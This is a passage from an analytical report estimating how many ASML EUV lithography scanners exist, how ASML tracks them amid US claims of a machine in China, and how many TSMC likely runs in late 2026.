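| Press release | Every quarter | None by type; only new and used lithography systems in total |
| Results presentation | Every quarter | A breakdown of system sales in a chart |
| Investor call | Every quarter | EUV revenue, High-NA machines sold, shipment plans |
| Statutory interim report | July | Exact units and revenue, Low-NA and High-NA separately |
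| Annual report | Once a year | Exact units, Low-NA and High-NA separately |

ASML's presentation for the second quarter of 2026 (ASML, 2026) lists total lithography sales for the last five quarters, but these figures again combine EUV with DUV. A count reported in the press, such as the 17 for the third quarter, can't be checked against ASML's own accounts until the annual report appears early the following year, so the last row of the running total is provisional until then.

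The bigger gap is in shipment data. ASML often mentions shipments when it talks about its plans, as with the 65 for 2026, but it does not regularly publish how many EUV machines left the factory. The quarterly chart of 2023 came from a talk by its engineers at a technical conference, and an updated version would remove most of the uncertainty about machines awaiting acceptance. ASML also does not break down its unit figures by buyer, so dividing the total among chipmakers requires other evidence.

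ASML has also stopped reporting its quarterly bookings, the value of the new orders it receives. In October 2025, ASML (2025) reported third-quarter bookings of €5.4 billion, including €3.6 billion for EUV. At the average price then, €3.6 billion would pay for about 15 Low-NA machines, or fewer if the orders included High-NA. ASML left bookings out of its releases on the 2026 quarters, which began in April, and in July it said only that order intake "remained extremely strong".

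Now that ASML no longer publishes bookings, outsiders have lost an independent check on its delivery plans, though the number of scanners that exist is unaffected. If ASML had announced 85 machines for a year but taken orders for only 50, bookings would have shown the shortfall in advance. Outsiders now have to rely on the company's own statement that its order book is nearly full.

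## Checking the total against ASML's own count of 2026

In spring 2026 ASML listed 340 EUV scanners, 314 of them running and 26 retired. Delivery figures suggest that it had shipped about 362 by then. Most or all of the other 22 were probably in transit or being assembled, and so were neither running nor retired. The two counts agree about as well as anyone could expect, but the estimate from deliveries could be off by about 14 scanners either way, so it can't show whether a single scanner is missing.

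### How the count became public

In April 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, asked ASML's senior managers whether one of their EUV scanners had reached China. According to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), the company responded with a presentation for officials in Washington, titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". Bloomberg obtained the presentation and reported its figures on 19 June: 314 scanners in use worldwide, 26 decommissioned and none in China. Other outlets took the numbers from Bloomberg, so their reports are not independent confirmation.

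Lutnick told ASML that Washington believed a scanner could be operating in China. In a separate claim, several unnamed senior US officials told Bloomberg that ASML had exported EUV-related equipment to China and was not acting in good faith. According to Tom's Hardware, this equipment included special systems for transporting EUV machines.

The officials said they had evidence for the second claim but declined to show it because it was sensitive. They did not say they had proof of a complete scanner in China. The commerce department did not answer when Bloomberg asked repeatedly whether it had such proof. Gore-Langton adds that the US had aired similar suspicions before, also without producing evidence.

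ASML denied both claims. In *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, Shah, Dey and Peverieri quote its statement to Reuters that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component, module or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". Taken literally, the statement does not cover a scanner that ASML shipped to another country and somebody then moved to China, but the presentation does, since it places none of the 340 machines in China. It is unclear whether a transport frame counts as equipment "to be used in" a scanner, but ASML separately told Bloomberg that it had shipped no EUV-specific equipment to China.

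The Dutch foreign ministry could have helped settle the matter, but it gave Reuters only a general description of its licensing rules. The rules require a licence for all equipment, components and technology they explicitly cover, and the ministry says it enforces this very strictly.

Both sides had something to gain. ASML wants to keep its remaining business in China. In the month of Lutnick's meeting, Washington proposed a law that would make allies adopt American export controls, and the proposal names ASML's equipment. These interests don't show who is right, but ASML's position is harder to prove because it has to account for every machine it has ever shipped, while the US could support its claim with one photograph or one address.

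Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in China. Signs of EUV work at a Chinese site might come from that project rather than from an ASML scanner, although no US official has publicly suggested this. The prototype would not belong in ASML's list or in the delivery total, because ASML did not make it.

Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, was sceptical of such reports in a May interview with TechCrunch, *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet*. He argued that reverse-engineering a machine requires having one, and that China has none. That is a fair objection to the idea of a close copy, but engineers who had worked on the original could bring a good deal of knowledge with them.

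Little new information has come out since June. In an interview that 凤凰网 reported on 2 December, Fouquet repeated that ASML knows the location and operating state of each EUV scanner. The article gives the same figures of 314 and 26, but it attributes them to the document already described in the foreign press, so they are not a new count. Neither this article nor the Tom's Hardware account breaks down the 314 by customer or country, apart from the zero for China.

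### How ASML knows where the scanners are

Fouquet told TechCrunch that every scanner ASML has shipped either is in use with a customer, where ASML tracks it, or was "dismantled and came back to us". ASML's evidence is its connections to the machines, its engineers, its involvement in any move and the return of old machines. ASML would detect only some kinds of disappearance from each of these.

| Evidence | What it would reveal | What it could miss |
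|---|---|---|
| Remote connection | A running scanner that stops, behaves oddly or goes offline | The location of an offline scanner; any scanner still in crates |
| ASML's engineers in the fab | An empty space where a scanner used to stand | A scanner in a store that nobody visits |
| Customers' need for help with a move | Any move that is meant to leave the scanner in working order | A move by someone who only wants to take it apart |
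| Return of retired scanners | A complete machine that never came back | Modules and spare parts |

The remote connection is the quickest of these. TechSpot quotes the presentation as stating that ASML automatically detects "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across the fleet. However, ASML can't tell from a lost connection alone whether a scanner has a network fault or someone has unplugged it for a move, so it has to ring the fab or send an engineer to find out. Chipmakers are short of these machines and have every reason to run them, so a scanner that stayed offline for weeks without an explanation would look suspicious.

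An owner could in principle send ASML false data from a scanner that had been moved elsewhere, but would also have to fake its repairs and spare-part orders and keep ASML's engineers out of the room. In an established fab, the engineers' visits are therefore better evidence than the data, because they would notice that a machine the size of a bus was missing. Their visits are weaker evidence for a scanner in storage, which needs no repairs. ASML's own staff also assemble new scanners, so they would notice if a crated one never arrived for assembly.

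ASML also controls who learns to service the machines. Fouquet said that the company separated staff with access to EUV technology, documents and training from those without it early on, and that its team in China has no access. ASML's employees in China therefore could not keep a scanner running there. This makes a working scanner in China unlikely, but former employees might be able to maintain one, and the Reuters report about the prototype suggests that some have gone to work on EUV there.

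According to the presentation, customers "cannot remove, transport, or relocate EUV systems without ASML involvement", because the machines need special handling. This is convincing if the scanner has to print chips again after the move, but misaligned mirrors would matter much less to someone who wants to study the machine. Even then, a chipmaker would have to give up a machine worth over €200 million and hide its absence from the only company that could supply another.

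The records of retired scanners have a different weakness because they list whole machines and don't track the modules that ASML reuses from dismantled ones. The totals would still be 314 and 26 if ASML or anyone else had sent EUV modules or transport frames to China. The presentation therefore directly answers Lutnick's question about a complete scanner, but it can't settle the officials' complaints about equipment.

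Dutch export licences give a partial check from outside the company. They should record a scanner's first shipment out of the Netherlands, but a later move, such as from one Asian country to another, would not pass through Dutch customs. ASML holds all the other evidence, and outsiders would need independent verification to rely on it fully.

### Reconciling 340 with the deliveries

The press reports do not give the date of ASML's count. ASML wrote the presentation after Lutnick's meeting in April, and Bloomberg published the figures on 19 June, so the count presumably dates from between the beginning of April and the middle of June. The midpoint is about 9 May.

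ASML had recognised the sale of about 348 scanners by the end of March and 364 by the end of June. If sales were spread evenly over the quarter, the total by 9 May was about 355. Two corrections turn this total into an estimate of how many machines were running or retired.

The first correction adds scanners that ASML had shipped but not yet recognised as sales. There were between 0 and 15 of these at the end of 2025, and the same range seems reasonable for May. The second correction subtracts scanners in transit or being assembled. ASML recognised 32 sales in the first half of 2026, and installation takes three to six months, so between 16 and 32 machines had not yet printed anything.

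| Step | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised by the end of March 2026 | 348 | 344 to 354 |
| Recognised from then until the count | +7 | 0 to 14 |
| Shipped but not yet recognised | +7 | 0 to 15 |
| **Total shipped** | **362** | |
| In transit or in assembly | −24 | 16 to 32 |
| **Running or retired** | **338** | **324 to 352** |
| ASML's list | 340 | |
| **Unexplained remainder** | **2** | |

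The range in the first row comes from the early models, of which there were between 17 and 27. Taking the lowest or the highest value in every row would give 312 or 367, but the errors are unlikely all to point the same way. If they are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(5² + 7² + 7.5² + 8²) ≈ 14

The remainder of two machines is much smaller than the uncertainty, and some of the agreement is luck. Moving the count date by two weeks would double the remainder or remove it.

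The largest assumption is that ASML left out the machines in transit and in assembly. If it included them, its list is 22 short of the delivery estimate, which is hard to explain. The reports also describe the 314 as machines "in use" or "operating", and ASML can only monitor a scanner remotely once it is connected. Fouquet's remark that all shipped scanners are either in use or back with ASML conflicts with this assumption, since scanners still in crates are neither, but he was probably simplifying for a general audience.

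ASML might also have arrived at 340 by taking its list from the end of 2025 and including machines in assembly. It had recognised 332 sales by then, and adding seven for machines awaiting acceptance gives 339. This fits as well as the first explanation, so we can't choose between them by arithmetic.

The first is more plausible, because ASML was answering a question about the present and says it monitors the machines continuously. The choice makes almost no difference to the number of scanners running in May. ASML's interim report shows 25 EUV scanners recognised in the first half of 2025, which leaves 23 for the second half. About 17 would have been in transit or in assembly at the end of the year, and most of those would have been running by May.

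Omitting the early models could have caused a larger discrepancy. If ASML had started its list with the NXE:3400B, as its engineers did in their 2023 slides, the delivery estimate would fall by 21, to 317, and ASML's figure would be 23 too high. All 26 retired scanners would also have to be NXE:3400Bs or later models, at most nine years old, at a time when chipmakers are queuing for new ones. The 26 are much more likely to be mainly early machines. If all 21 early machines have been retired, only about five later ones have. The list might still omit the half-dozen NXE:3100s, since a difference of six is well within the error.

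The remaining candidates are too small to test:

- The two demonstration tools of 2006 are not in the delivery total. If ASML counted them as retired, the remainder would be zero, but that is no evidence that it did.
- ASML's list would be a few machines longer if it included the company's development machines and the High-NA scanner in the laboratory it runs with imec. Fouquet spoke only of scanners that ASML had shipped, which suggests that the list leaves them out.
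- The scanner that SMIC bought but never received could be in the delivery total only if ASML had recognised the sale anyway, which is unlikely.

The reconciliation makes a large error in either count unlikely. If the delivery total had included 40 scanners that did not exist, or ASML had left 40 existing ones off its list, the difference would have shown up. The reconciliation is nearly useless for settling the dispute about China, because one diverted scanner would change the result by only one and the error is 14. Both counts rest on what ASML reports. If the company had lost a scanner and kept it on the list as running, the two totals would match just as closely as they do now.

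### The running fleet in December 2026

About 350 EUV scanners should be running at the end of December 2026. The simplest way to estimate the number is to start from ASML's list:

running in December = 314 + machines started since May − machines retired since May

Most scanners that start work during this period will have shipped three to six months earlier. If the delay is four and a half months, the machines that start between 9 May and the end of December shipped between late December 2025 and mid-August 2026. These are the 32 from the first half of the year and about half of the 17 that ASML sold in the third quarter, or roughly 40 in all. A delay of three months gives 42 and a delay of six months gives 38 or 39, so the total depends little on how fast fabs install the machines.

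This brings the fleet to about 354 before retirements. There should be few of those, perhaps none and at most five, because most of the slow early models are already gone and the shortage of new scanners gives chipmakers a reason to keep and upgrade the old ones. Subtracting a few leaves about 350.

Adding expected 2026 shipments to earlier ones gives nearly the same total. ASML had shipped about 339 scanners by the end of 2025, including those whose sale it had not yet recognised. In July, ASML (2026) expected to ship about 65 Low-NA machines during the year. That figure excludes High-NA machines, whereas the plan for over 60 machines in Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments* (2026) includes them. Adding about four High-NA machines would bring the total shipped to 408.

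| State at the end of December 2026 | Best estimate |
|---|---|
| Running | 351 |
| In transit or in assembly | 29 |
| Retired | 28 |
| **Total shipped** | **408** |

More scanners are in transit or in assembly than in May because ASML has planned so many shipments for the last months of the year. About 20 would be waiting if installation took three months, and about 37 if it took six. The two methods share much of their data, so their agreement mainly shows that the arithmetic is consistent.

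A reasonable range for the running fleet in December is 325 to 365. The upper end allows for ASML's 314 having been counted earlier. If those scanners were running at the beginning of April, about six more would have started up before 9 May, and the December figure would be about 360. The lower end allows for the 314 including the roughly 24 scanners still in transit or assembly in May. Only about 290 would then have been running in May, and the fleet would reach 330 by December, or slightly less after retirements. This case is less likely because it leaves 22 machines unexplained in the reconciliation.

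Missing the target of 65 would make little difference to the number of scanners running in December. To be running by New Year, a scanner must ship by the end of September, even if the fab installs it in three months, which is unusually fast. Most scanners shipped in the last quarter will start running in the first half of 2027. The running fleet will reach about 380 once the 29 machines in transit or in assembly are ready, probably around May.

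## Estimating a chipmaker's scanners from its wafer output

Most owners do not publish how many scanners they have, but an outsider can estimate the number from the amount of work their fabs do:

scanners needed = (wafer starts per month × EUV exposures per wafer) ÷ (wafers one scanner exposes per month)

The estimated number of scanners is the number of exposures the fab has to make in a month divided by the number one scanner makes in a month. A wafer that passes through a scanner 20 times counts as 20 exposures.

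| Term | Where outsiders find it | Rough uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts per month | Company statements, analysts, trade press | 10% for an announced figure, 50% for a new process |
| EUV exposures per wafer | ASML's averages, press reports on single processes | 20% for logic chips, much more for memory |
| Wafers one scanner exposes per month | ASML's records and fleet totals | A factor of two or three |

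Wafer starts are the easiest of the three to find, but the figures are often uncertain. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*, a blog post, puts TSMC's 2 nm capacity at about 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and mentions estimates as high as 140,000. Using the higher figure would raise the scanner estimate by more than half. Capacity is a better input than actual starts, because a fab running at half capacity still has all its scanners.

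### A worked example

A fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month and exposes each one 20 times with EUV needs 2 million exposures a month. The number of scanners it needs then depends on how many wafers each scanner exposes a day.

In February 2022 an NXE:3600D became the first scanner to expose more than 3,000 wafers in one day, according to Maas and colleagues. At 3,000 wafers a day, a scanner exposes 90,000 in a 30-day month, and the fab needs about 22 machines. ASML (2019) reported more than 2,000 wafers a day from an NXE:3400C "under customer memory production conditions". At 2,000 a day, a scanner exposes 60,000 wafers a month, and the fab needs about 33 machines.

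Both figures describe a single machine running well. Tom's Hardware's *ASML Receives Record 23 EUV System Bookings* (2019) gives a rule for a whole fab, saying that one processing 45,000 wafers a month needs one scanner per EUV layer. That is 1,500 wafers a day per scanner, which raises the estimate to about 44 machines. The rule presumably allows for repairs and some spare capacity.

### What the average scanner exposes

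The slides by Maas and colleagues can also be used to calculate an average for the whole fleet. They give running totals of 4, 10, 26, 59, 111 and 124 million exposed wafers, but the chart's layout leaves some doubt about the dates. ASML's *2021 Annual Report* confirms two of them, giving 26 million by the end of 2020 and more than 59 million by the end of 2021. The 10 million total is therefore for the end of 2019, the 111 million for the end of 2022 and the 124 million for March 2023.

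The first value, 4 million, is for the end of 2018, though press reports from the time disagree about the dates. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019) gave a total of 4.5 million wafers, 2.5 million of them since January 2018. *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* (Cutress, 2019) assigned the 2.5 million to 2019, while *AMSL* (Tom's Hardware, 2019) assigned them to 2018. The 2018 date is nearly right, because if the total was 4 million at the end of 2018 and 10 million a year later, it must have passed 4.5 million early in 2019.

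Subtracting each total from the next gives the number of wafers exposed in each period. The table shows that number divided by the average number of scanners, counting only the NXE:3400B and later models. The last column assumes that a scanner starts work four and a half months after it ships.

| Period | Wafers exposed (million) | Average number shipped | Wafers a day per shipped scanner | Wafers a day per running scanner |
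|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 | 39 | 430 | – |
| 2020 | 16 | 66 | 670 | 810 |
| 2021 | 33 | 104 | 870 | 1,020 |
| 2022 | 52 | 151 | 950 | 1,080 |
| January–March 2023 | 13 | 186 | 780 | 880 |

A similar calculation in *Assessing EUV Wafer Output* (Chen, 2023) gives 904 wafers a day per shipped scanner for the last quarter of 2022, or fewer than 40 an hour. At the 2022 average of 1,080 a day per running scanner, the fab in the example would need about 62 machines, nearly three times as many as at the record rate.

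Individual scanners vary widely around the average. The 51 scanners that each exposed more than half a million wafers in 2022 averaged at least 1,370 a day and did about half of the world's EUV exposures. The others, with about 80 running at any one time, averaged at most 900 a day. An owner with mostly busy scanners could therefore need a third fewer of them than an owner with mostly less busy ones to produce the same output.

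### Why the average is so far below the record

The NXE:3400C, the middle of the three main models in use in 2022, is rated at 135 wafers an hour at a dose of 30 mJ/cm². That is 3,240 wafers a day, so the average scanner ran at about a third of its rated throughput.

Downtime accounts for a fairly small part of the gap. Cutress reports that EUV scanners were available about 75% of the time in 2019, or 85% excluding time spent on upgrades, and Chen cites a later figure of more than 90%. Even at 75% availability, an NXE:3400C could expose 2,430 wafers a day.

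Exposure dose matters more. At 50 mJ/cm², the same machine would process about 95 wafers an hour, or roughly 2,050 a day if it was available 90% of the time. Dose alone can't explain the remaining gap between 2,050 and 1,080 wafers a day, because the average dose would have to be about 110 mJ/cm², and Fomenkov lists 37 mJ/cm² for a test resist of 2019. Chen considers doses above 100 mJ/cm², which would reduce random printing defects, but notes that they would undo much of the work done to make scanners faster.

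Chipmakers can improve both dose and downtime. TSMC said in 2024 that it had doubled the daily wafer output of each EUV tool since 2019 by adjusting the dose and the resist, according to Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools*. AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* (2024) reports that the company had ten times as many tools as in 2019 and exposed thirty times as many wafers, which implies that output per tool tripled. Neither figure proves that TSMC gets more wafers from each scanner than its competitors do, since the average across all chipmakers' scanners also more than doubled between 2019 and 2022.

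The 2022 fleet also included many older machines. For the same output, a fab using only NXE:3400Bs, rated at 112 wafers an hour, would need over 40% more scanners than one using NXE:3600Ds, rated at 160.

Development work lowers the average further because engineers expose a few wafers, measure them and change the settings. Most High-NA scanners are still doing this kind of work, so their output gives an idea of the rate. They had exposed a little over 400,000 wafers by the end of 2025 according to ASML, or 500,000 according to Malik in *The Future Of EUV*. By about the end of August 2026, when ten were running, the total was more than 1.35 million, according to TrendForce. Each scanner therefore exposed only some 350 to 500 wafers a day over those roughly eight months.

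Chen concluded that development and idle time took up most of the fleet's hours and that production wafers might need as many as 57 exposures each. The 57 seems to be a mistake. His average of 904 wafers a day adds up to 14 million exposures a quarter, but he divides this total by the number of exposures per wafer and treats the result as monthly production. The monthly total is about 4.7 million exposures. Spread over the 250,000 wafers a month that he assumes for world production, that is about 19 exposures each, which is ordinary for advanced logic.

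He is probably right about the idle time, though. At a dose of 50 mJ/cm² and 90% availability, the average scanner in 2022 could still have exposed about twice as many wafers as it did. The other half of its time went to development, waiting for wafers, and sitting in new fabs that were still ramping up, but outsiders can't tell how much went to each.

The fleet has had slack at times. ASML (2021) reported 9 million exposed wafers for the last quarter of 2020, or about 1,500 a day per running scanner. The quarterly average for 2021 was only slightly over 8 million, even though the fleet was considerably larger. Output per scanner fell again in early 2023, and in mid-2024 ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2024* (2024) described logic and memory customers' use of lithography machines as still improving.

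### Exposures per wafer by process

Logic chips, such as processors, need far more EUV exposures than DRAM, the main type of computer memory. In 2019 ASML projected about 10 EUV layers for 7 nm logic and 20 for 5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware. *End Markets, Wafer Demand and Lithography Spending* (Harchandani, 2024), a presentation to ASML's investors, gives an average of 19 to 21 exposures for all logic at 7 nm and below in 2025, rising to 25 to 30 in 2030. The newest processes must be above the average, so 25 is a better guess than 20 for a 2 nm fab.

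DRAM makers differ in how many layers they print with EUV. SK Hynix used EUV for one layer in its 1a generation and four in 1b, and it planned five or more for 1c, according to TweakTown's *SK hynix ramps 1c DRAM to 6 EUV layers*. TrendForce reports that Samsung planned more than five for its own 1c. But Lee (2025), a Korean press report, says Samsung had decided to use 30% fewer EUV layers than it had planned two or three years earlier. If TrendForce's figure doesn't already include that cut, Samsung's number is closer to four. Lee also reports that Micron's equivalent generation, 1γ, used EUV for only one layer.

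| Process | EUV per wafer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm logic | About 10 layers | Tom's Hardware, 2019 projection |
| 5 nm logic | About 20 layers | Tom's Hardware, 2019 projection |
| Logic at 7 nm and below, 2025 | 19–21 exposures | Harchandani |
| Logic at 7 nm and below, 2030 | 25–30 exposures | Harchandani, forecast |
| SK Hynix 1a / 1b / 1c DRAM | 1 / 4 / 5–6 layers | TweakTown |
| Samsung 1c DRAM | More than 5 layers, or about 4 | TrendForce, Lee |
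| Micron 1γ DRAM | 1 layer | Lee |
| DRAM average, 2025 | 5 exposures | Harchandani |
| DRAM average, 2030 | 7–10 exposures | Harchandani, forecast |

Fabs split the finest patterns over two or three exposures, so a count of layers gives only a minimum number of exposures. Malik reports that Intel replaced three Low-NA exposures with one High-NA exposure. ASML's averages avoid the undercount, but they count each High-NA exposure as two Low-NA ones, so a fab that uses both types requires a separate calculation for each.

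ASML's average of five EUV layers can't apply to every DRAM wafer. According to TrendForce, 1c made up only about 13% of SK Hynix's DRAM production in the second quarter of 2026. Even if all the rest had been 1b, with four EUV layers, the company's average would have been about 4.3. Micron's average would have been at most one. ASML's figure presumably describes only the newest processes, and applying it to all of Micron's wafers would give a scanner estimate at least five times too high.

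### The same fab with current machines

A new fab would buy NXE:3800Es. ASML's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) reports that by mid-2025 the company had brought most of those in the field up to full specification. At 220 wafers an hour, each machine could in theory expose 5,280 a day, but its actual daily output has to be inferred from the performance of older machines.

A third of the rated output, the fleet average of 2022, gives 1,760 wafers a day. Three quarters, the share that the best NXE:3600D managed over a week that year, gives 3,960. Half is a reasonable middle value, because the 2019 rule also works out at about half the rating of the machines then on sale (46% for the NXE:3400C and 56% for the NXE:3400B, both at 30 mJ/cm²). For 100,000 wafer starts a month, the formula then gives these numbers of scanners:

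| Exposures per wafer | At 1,760 wafers a day | At 2,640 wafers a day | At 3,960 wafers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38 | 25 | 17 |
| 25 | 47 | 32 | 21 |
| 30 | 57 | 38 | 25 |

World production gives some support for the middle column. Harchandani forecast that demand in 2025 would be 0.7 million wafer starts a month for advanced logic and 1.7 million for DRAM. At 20 exposures per wafer, the logic alone needs 14 million exposures a month. Five exposures on every DRAM wafer would add 8.5 million, which is certainly an overestimate.

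About 270 scanners were running in mid-2025, based on ASML's count of 314 in spring 2026 minus the forty-odd that started work after mid-2025. Each would have had to expose 1,700 wafers a day if DRAM is excluded, or 2,800 if the full 8.5 million is included. That is 45% to 72% of the rated throughput of an NXE:3600D. The average scanner had probably become much busier since 2022, although this result depends on a forecast made a year in advance, and some 7 nm wafers need no EUV.

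A DRAM fab of the same size needs far fewer machines. If each scanner exposes 2,640 wafers a day, a fab starting 100,000 wafers a month needs about eight scanners for six exposures per wafer, and only one or two for a single exposure. With so few machines, whether the chipmaker keeps a spare can change the total by half.

### What the estimate can settle

The formula is most reliable as a lower limit. Even if every NXE:3800E ran nonstop at its full rated speed, the fab in the example would need 13 of them for 20 exposures per wafer. If someone reported that it had only eight, the wafer starts, the exposure count or the report would have to be wrong.

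A best estimate is much less exact. Suppose that wafer starts and exposures per wafer are each uncertain by 15%, and output per scanner by 35%. If the errors are independent, they combine to about 40%, so an estimate of 32 scanners has a range of 19 to 45. The calculation also misses scanners that are still in crates or used only for research, and it can't show that an owner has moved or lost a machine.

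Output per scanner matters less when the total number of scanners is known and only needs to be divided among owners. If all owners use their scanners equally heavily, each owner's share of the scanners equals its share of the exposures, so the uncertain average output per scanner doesn't affect the result. On Harchandani's figures, logic accounted for at least 62% of exposures in 2025, which implies at least about 170 of the 270 running scanners. The weakness of this method is that it assumes equal use, which was far from true in 2022.

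Growth in an owner's output is poor evidence of scanner purchases. Some of the growth may come from upgrades, and a fab running at half capacity could double its production without buying a machine. The conversion from wafer output to scanner count will change again with the NXE:3800F, which Tom's Hardware expects around 2027 at more than 260 wafers an hour. An estimate for a particular firm therefore needs a date, a mix of scanner models and, preferably, at least one year in which the firm's actual scanner count is known.

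## How many scanners TSMC owns

TSMC probably has about 180 EUV scanners running in late 2026, just over half of the world's fleet. The company doesn't publish the number. It has disclosed only its share of the world's installed EUV machines, which was 42% in 2019, about 50% in 2020 and 56% in 2023, and that its own fleet grew tenfold between 2019 and 2023. Those figures allow a fairly close estimate of its fleet at the end of 2023. The 2026 estimate is less certain because it depends on how many of the scanners delivered after 2023 went to TSMC.

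### What the shares leave open

TSMC calculated the 2020 share from ASML's public statements and its own purchase records, as Cutress reported in *TSMC* (2020). It knew its own number but had to estimate the world total, because ASML publishes sales rather than installations and buyers didn't install every scanner they received. GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker that gave up on 7 nm, installed only one of its two early scanners and then sold both. Cutress doesn't name the buyer, which may have been ASML, but a register would have to record both sales.

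Cutress applied the 50% share to the about 71 machines shipped by mid-2020 and estimated that TSMC had 30 to 35. Counting only the newer models already running gives about 28.

TSMC presented the figures for 2019 and 2023 at its 2024 symposium, without giving a month for either year. In AnandTech's table of them, the 56% is a share of the "installed base", while the tenfold growth is in "cumulative tools", which might include machines that TSMC had bought but not yet installed. The table dates the 56% to 2023, but the accompanying article dates it to 2024. The better reading is 2023, because *TSMC now reportedly operates over half of global EUVs, weighs high-NA adoption* (Liang and Ke, 2024) says TSMC later told The Register that the tenfold growth ran to 2023.

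### From shares to machines

ASML had shipped 27 scanners of the NXE:3400 generation by the end of 2018, and most of them would have been running by about May 2019. TSMC's 42% share comes to 11 machines. Eleven out of 27 is 41%, but the share rounds to 42% if TSMC counted 26 machines worldwide. Industry sources quoted by Liang and Ke also put TSMC's 2019 fleet at about ten, but they seem to have divided the 2023 fleet by ten, so their figure is not independent evidence.

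Ten times 11 is 110 scanners in 2023. But ASML had recognised the sale of 240 EUV scanners by the end of that year, and 56% of 240 is 134. The gap of 24 machines probably comes from what TSMC counts as installed. If the shares and the tenfold growth describe the same machines, the world's fleet must have grown by

10 × 42% ÷ 56% = 7.5 times

and 27 × 7.5 is about 202. That is very close to the number of newer scanners running at the end of 2023. Taking the 21 early models out of the 240 leaves 219, and about 17 of those were still in transit or in assembly. TSMC's 56% of the remaining 202 is 113, which agrees with the tenfold growth.

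Other readings of the 2019 share fit much worse. If the 42% referred to all 53 newer scanners shipped by December 2019, TSMC would have had 22 then and 220 four years later, nearly every EUV scanner in the world. Including the early models in the 2019 total gives a similar result.

| Date | Newer scanners running worldwide | TSMC's share | TSMC's scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 27 | 42% | 11 |
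| August 2020 | 56 | About 50% | 28 |
| December 2022 | 156 | 54% (calculated) | 84 (industry sources) |
| December 2023 | 202 | 56% | 113 |

The figure of 84 scanners for 2022 also comes from Liang and Ke's sources. Their article describes TSMC as having acquired 84 systems in 2022 and more than 100 in 2023, but these must be running totals, because ASML shipped only 54 EUV scanners to all its customers in 2022. A total of 84 gives TSMC a share of 54%, which is between its own figures for 2020 and 2023. This supports the conversion, unless the sources calculated the 84 from the same shares.

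### Press estimates and reported orders

Tom's Hardware puts TSMC's total at 130 scanners in mid-2024 and, in a September 2025 article, at "around 200", without giving a source for either number. The figure of 130 is plausible, since about 225 newer scanners were running in mid-2024 and 56% of them would be 126.

The figure of 200 is almost certainly too high for 2025. To go from 130 to 200, TSMC would have had to add 70 scanners in about 15 months, but ASML sold fewer than 60 to all its customers in that time. According to the document that TechSpot described, ASML counted 314 running scanners in spring 2026. Even then, 200 would have been 64% of the total, while a 56% share would have been 176. The article may have added reported orders to the 130, since a forecast of 65 purchases for 2024 and 2025 brings the total to 195.

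TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Invests over USD 12.3 Billion in EUV* (2024), citing the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, forecast that TSMC would receive 30 EUV machines in 2024 and 35 in 2025. It also forecast that ASML would deliver 53 machines in 2024 and more than 72 in 2025, but ASML sold 44 and 48. If TSMC had still received all 65, it would have taken 71% of the world's supply while Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and Micron were also buying. TSMC's deliveries probably fell short along with everyone else's. Its share of the forecast total was 52%, and the same share of the 92 machines actually sold is 48.

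It's also unclear whether the 30 and 35 are deliveries or orders. The report gives a waiting time of 16 to 20 months, so a machine ordered in 2024 would usually have arrived in 2025 or 2026.

By contrast, an earlier report gave figures that were too low. In late 2020 Tom's Hardware, citing the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, wrote that TSMC had ordered at least 13 scanners for 2021 and might need 16 or 17. But going from 28 scanners in August 2020 to 84 at the end of 2022 takes an average of about 24 new machines a year. TSMC presumably ordered more for 2021 after the report came out.

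TSMC's total spending is even less useful for estimating how many scanners it buys. In October the company kept its 2026 plan at up to $64 billion, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Keeps 2026 Spending Plan at Up to $64 Billion* (2026). Thirty scanners would cost about $8 billion, an eighth of that budget, at the roughly $260 million each that SK Hynix agreed to pay. An outsider couldn't tell from the total whether TSMC had bought ten more or ten fewer.

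### TSMC's share of deliveries since 2023

The 56% share is the latest published. TrendForce's *Behind TSMC's High-NA EUV Deferral* (2026) still quoted it in May, but suggested that it was becoming outdated because memory makers were buying so much. TSMC has not given a number in its recent statements. Its sustainability site says that its EUV fleet keeps growing, and that it expects a new power-saving system to cut a machine's yearly electricity use by about 8% and save 190 million kWh in total by 2030. Calculating the number of machines from those figures would require knowing how much electricity one machine uses. TrendForce reports that the chairman, C.C. Wei, confirmed in June that TSMC had bought High-NA machines, but joked that it would be "a bit embarrassing to say how many".

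ASML's sales by country suggest that TSMC's share of new machines has fallen. South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix are the EUV buyers, accounted for 45% of ASML's sales in the first quarter of 2026, up from 22% in the previous quarter. In the second quarter, South Korea accounted for 43% and China for 14%, down five points, according to TrendForce. China can't buy EUV scanners, so its purchases must be excluded to use these figures as a guide to EUV sales. South Korea's share of the remaining sales was 56% in the first quarter and 50% in the second, which leaves 44% to 50% for all other buyers, including TSMC, Intel, Micron and Rapidus.

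The sales figures are only a rough guide, because they include DUV machines and the mix of DUV and EUV may differ between countries. Still, TSMC probably received less than half of the EUV scanners sold in early 2026, and 40% is a reasonable guess. For 2024 and 2025, the scaled-down purchase forecast supports a share of about 50%.

| Scanners | Worldwide | TSMC's share | TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running by the end of 2023 | 202 | 56% | 113 |
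| Shipped in 2023 but not yet running | 17 | 56% (assumed) | 10 |
| Sold in 2024 and 2025 | 92 | 50% (assumed) | 46 |
| Sold from January to mid-August 2026 | 40 | 40% (assumed) | 16 |
| **Running in December 2026, before retirements** | **351** | **53%** | **185** |

Retiring a few older machines would bring TSMC's fleet to about 180. The table leaves out scanners shipped since the middle of August, because most of them won't be running by December. If 40% of the roughly 29 scanners in transit or in assembly at the end of the year are going to TSMC, it will own about 12 more, or just over 190 in total.

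### Comparing the estimate with TSMC's wafer output

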